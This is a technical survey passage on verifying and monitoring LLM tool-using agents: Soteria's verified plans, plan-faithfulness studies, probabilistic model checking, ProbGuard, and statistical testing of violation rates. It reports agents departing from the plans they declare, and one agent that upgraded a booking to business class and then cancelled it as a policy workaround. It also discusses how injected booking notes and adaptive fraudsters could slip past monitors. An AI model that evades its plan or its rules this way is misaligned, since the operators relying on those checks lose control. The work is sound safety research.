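*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write plans with branches, which are verified before the agent calls any tool. The model writes in a small programming language, and each plan is a guarded transition system, a directed graph in which the nodes are stages of the procedure and each edge carries at most one action, usually a tool call. A guard is a condition on an edge, such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old", that must be true for the plan to follow that edge. A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely continue.

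Every tool has a contract consisting of a precondition P, which the arguments must satisfy before the call, and a postcondition Q, which the tool then guarantees for its result. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. The airline's permission rules and obligations are separate from these contracts and apply to the whole sequence of calls.

To verify a plan, Soteria works out what must be true whenever a run reaches a given state s. This is the symbolic state Σ(s), a formula that covers all possible runs at once. Suppose an edge leads from s to s′, has the guard g, and calls a tool with arguments x and result v. It contributes to Σ(s′) the formula

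Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q(x, v)

If several edges lead to s′, Soteria joins their contributions with "or". It then generates verification conditions, formulas that must be true for the plan to be correct, and passes them to the program verifier Dafny, which uses the solver Z3 to prove them:

| Check | What Dafny must prove | What a failure means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool contracts | Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(x) for every call | The plan may call a tool with invalid arguments. |
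| Progress | Σ(s) is satisfiable, and Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ | No run can reach the state, or a run can get stuck there. |
| Policy | Every rule holds at every accepting or halting state | Some run of the plan would break a rule. |

The policy check needs a history of tool calls, so Soteria numbers the steps as it goes through the plan and keeps a log for each tool that the rules mention, with the arguments and result of every call. These logs exist only in the proof. Soteria also tracks which results each variable depends on, so the airline could require a refund amount to come from the booking record. This rule would reject a plan that refunds an amount the model made up, but it would allow one that refunds ten times the ticket price, because that amount also depends on the record.

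### A cancellation plan that skips the check

In an example from He and colleagues, slightly simplified here, the airline allows cancellations only within 24 hours of booking and only after a check that the passenger has not flown. The second rule is F1. The model writes this plan:

```
LOOKUP:     b = lookup(r)         -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:  h = hours_since(b)    -> DECIDE
DECIDE:     if h <= 24            -> CANCEL
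            else                  -> REFUSE
CANCEL:     cancel(r)             -> DONE
```

DONE is an accepting state and REFUSE a halting one. The plan starts with a valid booking number r, and the symbolic state grows as follows:

| State | Symbolic state |
| --- | --- |
| LOOKUP | r is a valid booking number |
| CHECK_AGE | as in LOOKUP, and b is the record of booking r |
| DECIDE | as in CHECK_AGE, and h is the age of the booking in hours |
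| CANCEL | as in DECIDE, and h ≤ 24 |
| REFUSE | as in DECIDE, and h > 24 |

The contract check passes if the cancellation tool requires only a valid booking number. The progress check passes because h is always either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "h < 24" and "h > 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have left the agent stuck, and Dafny would have found the gap.

The policy check fails. Numbering the calls from 0, the log for cancel contains one call on r at step 2 when the plan reaches DONE, and the log for check is empty. For F1, Soteria has to prove that every entry i in the first log has a matching entry j in the second:

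∀i. ∃j. check[j].step < cancel[i].step ∧ check[j].r = cancel[i].r ∧ check[j].result = "not flown"

No such j exists, so Soteria rejects the plan and sends the model an error identifying F1 as the broken rule, with advice on fixing that kind of mistake. In the main experiments, the model could retry up to eight times.

Adding a call to check(r) is not enough, because the plan could ignore the result. A correct plan also has to branch on it:

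```
LOOKUP:       b = lookup(r)                      -> CHECK_FLOWN
CHECK_FLOWN:  f = check(r)                       -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    h = hours_since(b)                 -> DECIDE
DECIDE:       if f == "not flown" and h <= 24    -> CANCEL
              else                               -> REFUSE
CANCEL:       cancel(r)                          -> DONE
```

The symbolic state at CANCEL now includes f = "not flown". F1 holds at DONE because the check at step 1 comes before the cancellation at step 3, both concern r, and the guard ensures the right result. F1 also holds at REFUSE because the plan has cancelled nothing at that point.

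This plan would still fail under the report's five rules because it doesn't include the refund that O1 requires. Soteria would detect the missing refund before the cancellation, whereas a monitor would detect it only when the session closed. Adding refund(r) between CANCEL and DONE fixes the plan.

Even this plan does not remove the conflict between O1 and F2, because a fraud alert is not a tool call and appears in neither the plan nor the logs. If the plan looked up the mode at the start, the proof would still rely on that result after the mode had changed. Unlike a shield's model, tool contracts describe only what happens when the agent makes a call.

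### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs involving files, documents and command lines. The four baselines were an agent with the policy only in its prompt, NeMo Guardrails (which has a language model judge each call), AgentSpec, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, another runtime monitor. Each agent made one attempt per task. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table shows success rates in percent, with the best of the four baselines in each case:

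| Model | Airline: baseline | Airline: Soteria | Retail: baseline | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: baseline | Toolathlon: Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

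Soteria broke no rules in its 828 runs. No baseline followed all the rules in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark.

The largest gain was for Opus in the retail tasks, and much of it came from getting the agent to act. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It called the expected tool in only 57% of the tasks that required a change to the shop's data, compared with all of them when it used Soteria.

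On Toolathlon, Soteria's gains depend on whether tasks completed by breaking rules count as successes. If they do count, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria, while Haiku completed 20.9% with AgentSpec and 9.3% with Soteria. Many of the violations were omissions, such as writing a file without first listing the folder. Someone who cares less about such rules might prefer the agent that completes more tasks.

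In the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per task as the unguarded agent because it writes a new plan whenever the customer replies. For Opus on the airline tasks, the cost rose from $0.32 to $0.80. All the models with a reasoning-effort setting ran at low effort, so the baselines might have narrowed the gap if they had used as much computation as Soteria. The median planning time was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per turn, which a customer in a chat would probably accept. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with every model.

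The comparison with AgentSpec is also less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini ran the airline tasks five times, with three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Soteria still broke no rules, while AgentSpec followed them in 91.2% of tasks.

### Verified plans that still led to violations

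To see what each part of Soteria contributes, the researchers started with an unverified plan and added one part at a time. They used the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
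| + monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone made little difference. Some of the remaining violations may come from plans that Soteria could not fully verify, but the agent can also depart from its plan. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini and sub-plans, nearly all plans passed verification, yet the agent still broke a rule in 20% of tasks, so most of those violations were probably departures from the plan. The monitor had the largest effect. With Gemini, the agent completed 62% of tasks, including those with violations, both before and after the researchers added the monitor, but afterwards none of the completed tasks included a violation.

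The test has no configuration with the monitor but without a plan, so it doesn't show how well the agent would have done with the monitor's error messages alone, or how much of the final success rate depends on verified plans.

Sub-plans made the main plans much easier to verify. A sub-plan is a procedure, such as cancelling a booking, that Soteria has verified in advance. The main plan can call it like a tool, and the main plan's proof uses only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%, and the median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. Without sub-plans, the model often failed to fix a rule violation because doing so required redesigning the plan. Most of the errors that remained with sub-plans were syntax errors.

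This shortcut needs care when a rule covers more than one sub-plan. If one sub-plan cancels bookings and another pays refunds, the proof for the main plan contains neither inner call. The contracts must then include O1 in some form, for example as a guarantee that a refund is owed after the first sub-plan runs.

### Why full conformance is not surprising

As with Agent-C, the perfect score shows only that the monitor works, because the researchers measured conformance with the same rules the monitor enforces. The rules and the tool contracts could still be wrong or incomplete. The researchers spent a few hours per benchmark writing and checking the rules, and corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

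The published list of rules still has gaps. The airline policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula allows either amount in either case, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still satisfy it.

One run described by He and colleagues shows another gap. The policy lets passengers cancel business-class bookings. An unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark gave the run full marks. Soteria's monitor would have blocked this cancellation because the agent had not checked whether the passenger had flown. But if the agent had made that check and looked up the booking again after the upgrade, it would have satisfied both cancellation formulas.

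Nearly all the rules, like F1, require something to happen before an action or limit the action's arguments. Of the 98 rules across the three benchmarks, only two require a later action, namely reading a file back after writing or editing it. Plan verification can add the most to a monitor when the rules are obligations like O1, but the experiments hardly tested such rules.

The proofs also depend on the tool contracts. Soteria checks each result against the tool's postcondition and stops the run if the result violates it. This would catch a cancellation tool that returned a booking still marked as active, but not a check that returned "not flown" because the airline's database was out of date. This kind of contract also can't express that a tool works 99% of the time, which requires the probabilistic methods in the next section.

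Finally, a verified plan can still be useless, and so can a monitored agent. For example, a plan that refuses every request would pass all three checks.

### When the agent departs from its plan

A proof about a plan covers a run only if the agent follows the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents do this when nothing forces them to. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each wrote a plan and then chose their actions one at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful if the agent carried out all the steps that the researchers' script could score, in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. The table gives the range across the three models:

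| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of more than 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 0% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 4.2–11.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 0–3.6% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 5.4–32.5% |

The agents usually departed from their plans in three of the four settings, although some benchmarks had few very long plans and the script that matched actions to steps could have made mistakes. These plans were informal, and agents may follow Soteria's plans more closely because it keeps showing them the remaining steps.

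In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software, usually under instructions to find the bug, reproduce it, patch the code and validate the patch. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and raised the success rate. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, and even sensible extra steps could lower the success rate if they did not fit how the model usually worked. Verified plans carry this risk too, because a planner may have to add steps such as F1's check to satisfy the rules.

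Soteria has two ways of handling departures from the plan. The experiments used its normal mode, in which the agent may call any tool and the monitor checks each call against the rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for an alternative in the plan's remaining steps. If Soteria runs out of retries, it continues with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove. The monitor's guarantee still holds in that case because it does not depend on the plan.

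In strict mode, the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows at that point. This is closer to the production cell, where the engineers could rely on the robots to carry out their assignment. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and does not use the rule monitor. If the agent tries to cancel before the check, Soteria blocks the call and lists the available actions. It would also block a harmless lookup of a second booking the passenger had asked about, because the lookup is not in the plan.

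Oota and colleagues found that forcing agents to follow the structure of their plans can also improve results. Success rates rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. However, the best method on ALFWorld carried out several plans separately and kept the most promising outcome. The airline's agent cannot do that, since it would have to cancel the booking to see the outcome.

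Some agents never write a plan, and for them the monitor may be the only check. Others follow a workflow graph that a developer drew up in advance, and the language model fills in the individual steps. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks and searches them for dead ends and for paths that skip a required human approval. Both defects were common in the 18 workflows it tested, and checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives every step of a workflow a precondition and a postcondition, then proves that each step's precondition holds when the workflow reaches it. The proof assumes that the language model meets the postcondition at every step. For the airline, the step "confirm that the passenger has not flown" would count as correct in the proof even if the model answered without looking up the booking.

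## Giving probabilistic guarantees for controllers written by a model

The airline's shield blocked every cancellation, however unlikely a fraud alert was. An airline that can accept a small risk needs a check that calculates that risk. Engineers of self-adaptive systems have such a check, and researchers have recently applied it to controllers written by a language model.

### Calculating risks at run time

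In runtime quantitative verification, the controller keeps a probabilistic model of the system and its surroundings, and updates the probabilities as it observes what happens. A probabilistic model checker then calculates whether each option meets bounds such as "the robot collides with probability at most 0.3", and the controller chooses among the options that do.

The model checker usually analyzes a Markov decision process (MDP), M = (S, s₀, A, P). S is the set of states, s₀ is the initial state, and A is the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. A strategy specifies which action to take at each step. Under a given strategy, only the outcomes of actions are random, so the model checker can calculate the probability of a collision or an unpaid refund.

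Suppose the airline wants at most 0.5% of cancellations to end with the passenger unpaid. Its records show a 1% chance of a fraud alert at each step of a session. After an alert, a supervisor approves the refund in time in 80% of cases, and the agent then pays at once. If the agent always refunds immediately after cancelling, the passenger loses out only when an alert arrives between the two calls and no approval follows:

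0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

The rules may leave the agent some choice, for example by letting it send the passenger a message before it pays, which takes another step. The checker then has to assume the least favourable choice that the rules allow. For a requirement with an upper limit θ, the worst case w is the highest probability under any allowed strategy. For a requirement with a lower limit, it is the lowest. The margin m is the distance between the worst case and the limit, and is negative if the requirement fails:

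m = θ − w for an upper limit  
m = w − θ for a lower limit

| What the agent may do after cancelling | Worst case | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| refund at once | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| send at most one message first | 0.00398 | 0.00102 |
| send any number of messages first | 0.2 | −0.195 |

In the last row, the agent could go on sending messages until an alert arrives, which is bound to happen eventually.

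Now suppose alerts become more common, and their probability in the updated model rises to 3% per step. Even an immediate refund then has a worst case of 0.006, so the airline has to change something. If a second supervisor cut the share of unanswered requests from 20% to 10%, the worst case would fall to 0.003 and the agent could continue.

### A language model that writes rule lists

A probabilistic model checker can also compute a suitable strategy itself, but this is slow and the result fits only one environment. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), language models write controllers for reuse in many environments, and the model checker PRISM checks them in each one.

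The main example is a robot on a grid that must visit three goals in order while an obstacle patrols a fixed route. A move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and visit the goals in the right order with probability at least 0.8. On the way to each goal, it must also avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.7.

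The controller is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. One rule from the study amounts to:

```
!wall & closer & !risky & !obstacle & !early  ->  any
```

"!" means "not". The rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal without hitting a wall, running into the obstacle or entering a later goal too soon. "!risky" also excludes moves where the robot could slip onto the patrol route or into a later goal. In each state, the first rule that allows at least one move determines which moves the robot may make. Conditions may contain no numbers except 0 and 1, which makes it harder for the language model to write rules that work only on the maps it has seen.

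To check a list, PRISM takes the MDP of the map, removes every move the list forbids, and calculates the worst case for each requirement. If all the margins are non-negative, any controller that sticks to the allowed moves meets the requirements, even if it uses memory or chooses at random. The system normally also fixes an order of preference, which leaves only one allowed move in each state, and checks the list in that form.

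If a list fails on a training map, the language model receives a report on up to three failed requirements. For each one, the report describes the two states from which the robot is most likely to enter a position where it can no longer meet the requirement, such as a collision. It includes the rule responsible, the moves that rule allowed and the move that produced the worst case, but omits the best move. In one round, the robot following a list had only a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal. The report identified a downward move that could cause the robot to slip into the obstacle, and the model added "!risky" to the rule.

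The researchers run six or eight of these conversations, each with up to seven rounds. A conventional program then tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or swapping two adjacent rules, and keeps those that increase the margins.

### Four decisions before each run

An adaptation manager, the program that chooses a list for each new map, has four options:

| Decision | When the manager takes it | Cost |
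| --- | --- | --- |
| Retain | The current list passes on the new map. | one check, with a median of 2.7 seconds |
| Switch | The current list fails, but another stored list passes. | one check per stored list |
| Generate | No stored list passes. | a median of 808 seconds, plus the checks |
| Defer | The newly generated list also fails. | the robot does not run |

In one of the paper's examples, the current list respects the order of the second and third goals with a probability of 0.793, which is 0.007 below the required 0.8. No other stored list passes either, so the manager has a new one written for this map and the three maps the old list was written for. The new list reaches 0.822, so the manager deploys and stores it.

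Most maps did not need a new list. Arya and colleagues drew ten sequences of 12 maps at random and ran each with three different starting libraries of three lists. Stored lists were enough for 342 of the 360 episodes, usually without a switch. In three harder sequences that they built by hand, stored lists were enough for 92 of 108 episodes, and generating new lists raised this to 104.

Generating a list takes longer than computing a strategy for the same map with PRISM, so a list saves time only if it is reused. Computing a strategy took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. On 10 × 10 maps with related layouts, a list saved time overall after about nine maps, and on 14 × 14 maps after three.

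### How many new maps the lists could handle

The researchers tested three language models on maps that had played no part in writing the lists, most of them larger than the training maps. "Random grids" have obstacles in random places, while each "grid family" follows one layout pattern, such as rooms joined by doors. The table gives the share of test cases on which a controller passed every check, in percent:

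| Controller | Random grids | Grid families | Long Pac-Man games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3 | 89.4 | 0 |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1 | 94.4 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 60.2 | 0 |
| Decision trees using the same features as the lists | 57.7 | 59.7 | 0 |
| Decision trees using raw positions | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

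The paper's headline figure of about 90% is for Claude Haiku 5.5; the baselines reached at most 77%. The other two models also beat the baselines on average, though results varied a lot between runs. A person wrote features such as "risky" for each domain. On random grids, these features raised the decision trees' result from almost nothing to 57.7%.

In Pac-Man, the probability that the ghosts catch the player had to be at most 0.56. The rule lists came from games of 14 to 18 moves, and no controller passed in games longer than 20 moves. The test games had 50 and 100 moves. At 50 moves, even perfect play would have met the limit by only 0.009, so a controller had to be nearly perfect to pass. The rule lists came closest to the limit, but the manager rejects any controller that misses it. In a separate experiment, the manager deferred all 13 games of 25 or 30 moves because no generated list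 passed.

On a third benchmark, based on a Mars rover, the rule lists passed in every case, as did the trees that used raw positions. The lists' task was to find schedules that made the rover's software grant two conflicting requests at once, so this result concerns finding faults rather than protecting the rover.

### Whether the feedback helped

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using Claude Haiku 5.5:

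| Version | Random grids | Grid families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| New attempts from the original prompt instead of feedback | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Feedback, but no small edits at the end | 85.7% | 71.8% |
| The model's first answer only | 76.2% | 43.1% |

On random grids, dozens of new attempts were hardly better than the first answer, while feedback added about 14 percentage points with almost the same number of model calls. On the grid families, retrying accounted for most of the improvement over the first answer. Feedback did better than retrying there too, but coverage varied so much between runs that the gain is less certain.

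Earlier studies of deterministic tasks found that retrying worked about as well as reporting errors. Error reports may help more when chance is involved, because a failing list can look sensible and the checker can show exactly where the risk builds up. This is one possible explanation, which the study did not test.

### What a passed check guarantees

The guarantee comes from PRISM. If the language model wrote a list carelessly, or somebody tampered with it, the manager would deploy it only if it passed the same check as any other list. The 90% coverage measures how often the language model produced something useful, not the probability that the robot avoids a collision.

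Even on a map where every requirement on the list passes, the robot may hit the obstacle with a probability of up to 0.3 on the way to each of the three goals. PRISM checks these requirements separately. In the worst case, the collisions on the three legs would happen in different runs, and only 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 10% of runs would avoid the obstacle throughout. The true figure is probably much higher, but someone who cares about the whole journey should set a requirement that covers all of it.

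Arya and colleagues also assume that the MDP is exact, so the guarantee covers only the map as modelled. If the floor is wet and the robot slips more often than modelled, a list with a margin of 0.02 may no longer be good enough. When the map or the probabilities change, the manager has to check the list again, which takes seconds.

### What a tool-using agent lacks

The language model writes the list before the robot runs and takes no part in the run itself. The robot then follows fixed rules in an environment with a supplied MDP. The airline's agent, however, chooses its tool calls as it goes, and nobody has given it an MDP that covers passengers, supervisors and fraud alerts.

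*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, calls an explicit PRISM model infeasible for LLM agents because natural language gives them an effectively infinite number of states. That is true of a model that records every message, but the number of states is less of a problem for one that records only whether a refund is owed and which mode is in force, like the five-state model used for the shield.

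For such a small model, the airline can estimate the chance of a fraud alert or a late approval from its own records. It doesn't have to estimate what the language model will do, because the checker can take the worst case over all the calls the rules allow. A monitor could then let the agent choose among those calls, provided that PRISM had checked the full list before anyone narrowed it to one action per state.

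However, the airline's records describe past behaviour, and a fraudster can adapt to the agent. It would be safer to also treat the fraudster's moves as choices and take the worst case over them. The model also has to include every way a refund can go wrong. An agent with a command line can go wrong in too many ways for the approach to be practical.

### Learning the agent's habits from traces

Another way to get a model is to watch the agent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts how likely an agent is to break a safety rule later in its run. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

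The developer chooses a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of their values is an abstract state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs. If 31 of 184 transitions from a state ended with the stove on, the estimated probability of that outcome is about 17%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every transition that the developer considers possible, so that those missing from the recordings do not get a probability of zero.

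The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. PRISM uses it to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state on. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Threshold and response | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
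| --- | --- | --- |
| no monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.3, stop | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5, stop | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.7, stop | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.9, stop | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.9, warn | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but the agent could ignore them. At a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard warns the agent when the predicted risk exceeds 10%, yet 14.1% of outcomes with warnings were unsafe. The threshold controls when the monitor reacts but does not limit how often the agent breaks the rule.

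In a driving simulator, the monitor checked software that contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned of all seven violations and raised no false alarms on safe drives, but three of the warnings came less than a second before the violation. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

#### Why the estimates are not yet certificates

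ProbGuard can in principle come with a statistical guarantee. Let p be the true probability of staying safe and p̂ the estimate from the learned model. With enough traces,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

For an error ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Wang and colleagues calculate that their driving models need 185 to 1,016 traces. Their household models need 530 to 100,000 because that calculation uses a stricter form of the guarantee. The experiments used 30 traces per scenario or task, which the researchers say is too few for certification. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that also gives the figure of 185, allows an error of about 0.25 with 30 independent traces, so if the predicted safety is 0.9, the true safety could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.

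The other main assumption, which more traces would not remove, is that the agent's future depends only on its current abstract state. For example, two airline sessions may both be in normal mode with a refund owed, but in one the agent has just read a booking note with a hidden instruction to pay somebody else. If "has read untrusted text" is not among the chosen facts, both sessions are in the same abstract state and get the same prediction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such mistakes.

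The learned chain also reflects how the recorded agent behaved, so ProbGuard's prediction holds only for an agent that behaves like it. A new model or a new kind of attack can invalidate the prediction, and so can ProbGuard's own warnings, since the agent received none while the researchers recorded the traces. By contrast, a check on an MDP holds for any planner because it takes the worst case over everything the rules allow.

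*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating an MDP while the agent works. It records each tool call, re-estimates the MDP from the observed frequencies, and uses the model checker Storm to calculate figures such as the chance of success and the expected number of steps to completion. Koohestani applies it to RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, and suggests stopping runs that seem to be stuck in a loop. The paper describes a prototype and does not measure how accurate the predictions are.

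Continuous updating would let AgentGuard detect a change in behaviour, but only after the change appears in the traces. An action that the agent has never taken has no observed frequency. Koohestani uses the maximum probability of success as a forecast, but in an MDP this is the probability under the best possible choices, and the agent may choose badly. For a safety rule, the airline would need the maximum probability of a violation.

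### Multiplying guarantees across layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that shields, including those that use probabilities, need knowledge about an LLM agent's environment that nobody can have. They instead propose a contract for each of their three layers. Each contract states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees, with a probability attached, and one layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

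For the service robot, the first layer guarantees an acceptable plan (U), the second that the building is in a condition the robot is certified for (O), and the third that the robot moves safely (F). The chance that all three hold is then

Pr(safe) = Pr(U) × Pr(O | U) × Pr(F | U and O)

where "|" means "given". With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. The formula does not assume that the layers fail independently.

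If the airline knows only how often each layer fails overall, it can add up the failure rates. In the paper's example these are 5%, 10% and 8%, so the robot is safe in at least 77% of runs, even if no two failures ever coincide. One weak layer limits the whole system. If the second layer fails in a quarter of runs, at most 75% of runs can be safe, even if the other layers never fail.

One of the paper's other bounds is wrong. Bensalem and colleagues start from 0.77, add back 0.02 for the overlap between each of the three pairs of failing layers, and call the result, 0.83, a lower bound. But this calculation counts runs in which all three layers fail as safe, so the result can only be too high. Their exact figure, which subtracts those runs, is 0.826. The difference is tiny here, but a safety certificate must not overstate safety. The illustrative numbers are also inconsistent, because the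 paper gives both 0.826 and 0.857 as exact values for the same example.

The multiplication rule is basic probability and holds for any number of stages, so it doesn't support the claim that an agent needs exactly three layers. The airline could use it to see where the risk comes from, by separately measuring how often its monitor misreads a call, how often the booking record is out of date and how often a payment fails.

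Measuring the probabilities is harder. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of an LLM agent depends on the previous ones, so standard formulas for independent samples do not apply to individual steps. If several layers use the same language model, one misleading input can make them all fail. The airline would also have to measure all the probabilities again after replacing the model. The paper reports no experiment and describes its bounds as a target for certification until somebody solves these problems.

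*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared failures inside a single monitor. Its rules are written in Datalog, like FORGE's, but some of the facts are uncertain. For example, a detector may have a known probability of missing personal information in a message. The method calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and this limit holds however the errors are correlated.

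Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of messages with personal data, and a message goes out only if both miss it. If their errors were independent, 0.25% of such messages would get through. If both detectors have the same blind spots, as many as 5% could, so 5% is the only safe limit without further information. Even that limit holds only if the assumed error rates are accurate, and an attacker who learns how to phrase messages so that a detector misses them can push its error rate far above 5%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on standard benchmarks for agents that use tools or a command line.

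### Counting violations in test runs

An airline without a usable model can treat the agent as a black box and count its violations in test runs. *AgentAssay* takes this approach and repeats the tests after each change to the agent. The steps within a run depend on one another, but whole runs can be independent if each starts afresh with a task drawn at random from those the agent will face.

If the agent breaks the rules in a fraction p of such runs, the probability of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

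(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| 17 | 16% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

If the true violation rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 runs would be less than 5%. A single violation in 300 runs raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate to about 1.6%.

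The first row matches Agent-C's adversarial retail test, in which no harmful sequence succeeded in any of the 17 scenarios. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of attacks, the result alone could not rule out a 16% attack success rate. The case for Agent-C therefore rests mainly on the argument that its monitor blocks every call that breaks the rules.

Showing that violations are rare takes many test runs. An airline with 10,000 sessions a day and an upper limit of 1% on its violation rate could still see 100 violations a day. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a violation. In Soteria's airline tests, an unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.32 per task. At that price, the runs would cost $96,000, and the airline would have to pay that again for the next model.

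The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. If the airline runs ten tasks thirty times each, it learns a lot about those tasks but little about others. If it finds a violation, corrects the prompt and repeats the same tasks, the new runs no longer represent unseen tasks. The limit also stops applying when the airline changes the model, adds a tool or starts serving a different group of passengers.

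An attacker can undermine the calculation even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent breaks F2 for one booking note in 10,000. It would very probably pass a test of 300 random notes, and honest passengers would rarely cause a violation. But a fraudster can keep trying until he finds a note that works, then use it every time. Tests in which skilled people or other models search for such notes give a better idea of the danger, though the success rate depends on who searches and for how long.

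## Changing the rules while the agent is running

A1 switches the airline's agent from normal to restricted mode but doesn't specify what happens to work already under way. If the fraud alert arrives after the agent has cancelled booking 17 but before it has paid the refund, the airline has to decide which rules apply to the refund and whether the agent must still pay it.

### Governing policies and adaptation policies

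*PobSAM* (Khakpour, Jalili and colleagues, 2009) separates the rules that direct a system from the rules that replace them. Its model has actors, which do the work, and managers, which control the actors by sending them messages. Each manager has several configurations, and one is active at a time. A configuration contains governing policies of the form "when this event occurs and this condition holds, take this action", and adaptation policies, which determine when the manager switches to another configuration.

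An extended version, Khakpour, Jalili and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling of Evolving Self-Adaptive Systems*, writes an adaptation policy as ⟨o, e, ψ, λ, φ⟩ • c. Applied to A1, the parts are:

| Part | Meaning | In A1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o | priority over other adaptation policies | 1 |
| e | the event that triggers the change | fraud alert |
| ψ | the condition for starting the change | always true |
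| λ | the mode of switching, loose or strict | not specified |
| φ | the condition for completing the change | not specified |
| c | the new configuration | restricted mode |

There are two conditions because a system often cannot change safely at the moment of the event. Until φ becomes true, the manager is in a transitional state. In loose mode, it keeps enforcing the old governing policies during this time. In strict mode, it stops enforcing them and handles no new events.

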